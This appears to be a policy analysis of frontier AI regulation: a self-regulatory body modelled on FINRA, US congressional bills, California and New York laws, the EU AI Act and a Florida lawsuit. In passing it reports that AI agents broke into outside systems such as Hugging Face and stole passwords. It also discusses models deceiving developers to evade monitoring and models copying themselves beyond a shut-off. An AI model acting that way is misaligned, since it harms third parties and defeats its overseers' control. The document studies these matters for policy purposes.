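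The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices more than 3,000 brokerage firms. A firm that sells shares to the public has to join, pay FINRA's fees and open its records to FINRA's examiners. If they find that a broker cheated customers, FINRA can impose a fine or ban the broker from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts, among other failings.

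FINRA can do this only because federal law backs it up. An AI equivalent would need similar powers.

| Power | FINRA | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law makes almost every broker that deals with the public join | A law against training or selling frontier models without joining |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC generally has to approve them | Rules on testing, monitoring and incident reports, with an agency to approve them |
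| Inspection | Members must hand over records and answer questions | Access to training logs, staff and unreleased models |
| Punishment | Fines, suspensions and bans | Fines, and orders to pause a training run or delay a release |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | To the supervising agency, then to a court |

An executive order could not provide most of this. The law would probably also need to protect members from antitrust suits, at least when they agree on limits that slow everyone down, and to protect the secrets examiners see.

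Such a body could hire people who understand frontier models, pay them more than the government does and change its rules faster than Congress can. It would also deal with two weaknesses of the accord, since Microsoft and Amazon would have to join and no company could pick a lenient examiner. It could easily include Ro Khanna's demand that auditors report to a federal agency.

But frontier AI has far fewer companies than the brokerage industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can expel one without most investors noticing, and no single firm can dominate it. If the six signatories wrote rules by majority vote, the four whose models had broken into outside systems could write the rules on break-ins by themselves. FINRA reduces this problem by giving outsiders more board seats than industry members. An AI body would need at least the same arrangement, and its outside members would need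 their own staff so that they didn't depend on the companies for every technical judgement.

FINRA's record is mixed. It did not catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme and had been a prominent figure in FINRA's predecessor. The SEC did not catch him either, despite detailed warnings, so government supervision was no guarantee. FINRA also enforces rules that lawyers and accountants have refined for decades, while frontier AI has no settled way to measure the most important risks, as Ajeya Cotra pointed out about audits. A body with the power to fine AI companies would still have to decide what to fine them for.

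The courts could also limit how quickly an AI body acts. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private organisation probably cannot have the final say over who may stay in business. An AI body might need to halt a training run within hours, so Congress would have to let the supervising agency order the halt itself or review the body's order almost immediately.

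The nuclear industry may be a closer match, since it has few operators and one bad accident harms them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. The institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's directors acted only after the shutdown, when the institute took its complaints to them, and the two top executives soon left. No federal agency has comparable authority over an AI training run.

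## Binding rules in Congress, the states and Europe

On 29 September, the day Trump and the executives signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which covers much the same subject. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and make developers give the government access to a model 45 days before releasing it. Developers would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, stopped the bill by objecting, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

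### How one senator can stop a bill

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a debate or a roll-call vote if nobody objects. It suits minor bills, and two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and the tax agency's customer service, passed. A senator who tries it with a disputed bill usually expects to fail but wants an opponent to object in public. Warner's bill can still go through a committee as usual, though it would then generally need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

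Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has long argued that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States in AI. In 2025 he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal rules. He was unlikely to let a compulsory 45-day notice period pass without a debate.

Two weeks earlier, another Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, had blocked a bill from a member of his own party, John Kennedy of Louisiana, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. The bill would require companies to build an emergency shut-off for superintelligent models. The press called the shut-off a kill switch, but the bill's formal name is the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul argued that Congress could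 kill innovation by rushing to act before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

Paul's worry is reasonable for a law that tells engineers how to train a model. It is a weaker objection to requiring a shut-off, which OpenAI has since built for its own research computers without waiting for a law. A better objection is that a shut-off works only on machines the developer controls, so it would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

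Warner's earlier bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, rather than by the computing power used to train it. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model, though a developer might not know whether its model qualified until someone had tested it. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that a company would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing. The agency could therefore discover a serious problem after the model was already public.

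### The Senate talks

Other senators had been negotiating a bipartisan bill that went further. It centered on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove that it was taking such steps, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

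A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change as methods improve, but it leaves companies unsure what the law requires until an official or a court decides. The negotiators did not settle this. Their talks had stalled by the morning of the signing, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before November's elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

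### The accord's layers written as law

A House bill looks much more like the accord. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, a subject on which Trahan had already faced considerable pushback, ArcaMax reported. In July they introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

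The House of Representatives' July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines most of what the accord leaves open. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Nvidia would therefore be covered only if it had trained a model above the computing threshold, no matter how many chips it sold. Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This seems a mistake, because better training methods could produce equally dangerous models with less computing power.

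A covered company would have to publish a safety framework, including its risk thresholds, and follow it. Each year an outside auditor would check whether it had done so and assess its internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The company would have to give the auditor access to records, staff and systems, but it could insist that the auditor read secret material on its premises. It would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with reasons for the redactions.

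Like the accord's audit, this annual audit tests a company only against its own rules. For the very largest developers, the bill adds another reviewer, licensed by the government, to judge whether those rules are good enough. The reviewer would report at least twice a year, to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be poorly safeguarded and it had not warned of the problem, which would give it a reason to be strict that the accord's auditors lack.

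To pass, a company would need safeguards strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This test has the same flaw as Altman's way of comparing good and bad, since a model with enormous benefits could pass without a cheap safeguard that was worth adding.

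Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had happened. Losing control of a model would count, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI began treating the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident on 5 July. If it already understood what its agents had done, it would have had to report by 8 July. The report would go confidentially to the Commerce Department, so the hypothetical freight firm whose passwords were stolen might still not be told.

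Companies that break these rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that went without an auditor for a year would risk a fine of up to $365 million, far more than an audit is likely to cost. The government would know at once because it would not receive an audit report.

### Amodei's regulator and Anthropic's leaked bill

Dario Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. The new agency could require tests and audits of AI models, and block or reverse the release of any model not safe enough for the public, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The power to reverse a release matters because some dangers appear only in use, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA grounded in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

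The 737 MAX also shows how such a regulator can fail. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that caused the crashes. An AI agency would start with fewer experts than the FAA and no equivalent of aviation's engineering standards. Unless it paid well enough to hire people away from the laboratories, it would end up relying on the companies too.

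The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress was weaker than Amodei's proposal. Politico published the bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, presumably the FRONTIER Act.

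Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved after its disputes with the administration, because a court would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet. On the day OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, the government could hardly have shown that a catastrophe was about to happen. A better compromise would let the agency stop a model at once and give the company a court hearing within days.

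The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Three stronger bills in December

By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

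| Bill | Sponsors | Who checks the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verifiers | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Limits on how fast models improve |

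Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, the stage at which the summer's break-ins happened. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others, so the freight firm could claim compensation if it found out what had happened. The government could also require a company to keep meaningful human oversight of its research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on capability would leave that decision to the companies.

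The draft is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, those provisions would take effect in December 2028, and companies would have released several more generations of models by then.

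Neither these bills nor Warner's and Kennedy's have passed either chamber. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Pre-emption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has caused more trouble in these negotiations than audits have. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest state could set rules for the whole country that no one elsewhere voted for.

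Opponents reply that in the United States, only states have passed frontier AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws and put little in their place, the companies would have fewer duties than before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The two sides could agree on a federal minimum that states may exceed. That would not satisfy a company that wants a single set of rules, but it would keep Congress from weakening protections that already exist. The June draft, the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's bill had all included some form of pre-emption, but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

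### What California and New York already require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, so any voluntary promise a company writes into its framework becomes a legal duty. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

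Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though newspapers often describe the law as requiring companies to report any loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get round monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a good lawyer could argue either side of whether the clause applied. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap because it copies much of California's list of incidents but drops the injury requirement.

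In August OpenAI backed SB 53 and asked California to go further by requiring companies to monitor models during development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. OpenAI had just begun this monitoring itself, and a law would make its rivals pay for it too. The request is self-interested but sensible, because reports alone would not have caught the agents that summer.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's deadline for signatories to hire auditors. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban.

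Neither state requires an outside audit, so the accord goes further than state law on that point. The fines are small for companies of this size, since one with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

### Europe's powers

The European Union has much larger fines. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice details these duties and generally calls for independent evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

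These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For the same company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

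The Commission may soon use them. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

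Some lawyers think the companies have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption makes sense for a university experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less for a test that breaks into somebody else's computers. According to the Act's preamble, providers should manage the risks of the most capable models throughout their lifecycle, but a preamble is not binding, so the European courts may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, Europe's law has the same gap as the June order in the United States, which also applies to models shortly before release.

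### Florida asks a judge

Florida is trying to restrain OpenAI in court. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Sam Altman under consumer-protection law, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, the day before the signing, Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*).

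He wants the judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

The part about minors is more likely to succeed, because it concerns a product that Floridians use. To stop research in California, Uthmeier would have to persuade the judge that the research threatens Floridians with harm that money could not repair later, and that a state consumer law covers work done in another state. OpenAI can also now cite its four embedded assessors as independent guardrails, although none of them can stop a training run. Even people who want such a run stopped might prefer that an agency with technical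 staff decide, rather than a single county judge.

### Does the accord make a law more likely?

Opponents of regulation can cite the accord as a reason not to legislate. Trump told reporters at the signing that the industry had agreed on self-regulation, and if he thinks that settles the matter, he has a reason to veto a bill. But there is little sign that the accord stopped any legislation in September. Trump's opposition and a lack of consensus were already holding Congress back two weeks earlier, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). At about the same time, Everett and Gold (2026) found in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass a law before the elections was essentially gone.

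The evidence that voluntary promises can lead to laws is better. The companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California made such frameworks compulsory a few months after the companies' deadline. In October 2023, three months after the first White House promises, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which shows that rules are much safer in statutes.

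The signatories wrote that codifying their steps may make sense over time. Once all six have hired auditors, they will have a commercial reason to want Microsoft and Amazon to pay for audits too. The December bills appeared within ten weeks of the signing and were stronger than any earlier ones, so the accord did not satisfy Congress. The summer's incidents and the Democrats' victory in November probably did far more than the accord to prompt the bills. But a bill will need at least five Republican votes to reach 60 in the new Senate, and Trump could veto it.

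The accord is stronger on outside audits than some of these laws and bills, but it has nothing comparable on incident reports or penalties. Warner's two bills share a column, and details from the earlier one are marked.

| | Accord | Warner's bills | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, voluntary | Not passed | In force | In force, enforceable since August |
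| Models covered | Frontier models, without a definition | Earlier bill: models with seriously dangerous abilities | Models above 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models, with stricter rules above about 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside audit | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses | Government access 45 days before release (earlier bill: 21 days) | Not required | Code of practice generally expects outside evaluators, and the Commission can test models |
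| Incident reporting | None | 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent national security threats | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Publication | None | Earlier bill: a public registry of models | Safety framework and a report on each model | Summary of training data |
| Power to block a release | None | Earlier bill: release need not wait for the NSA's tests | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
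| Penalty | None | Earlier bill: at least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
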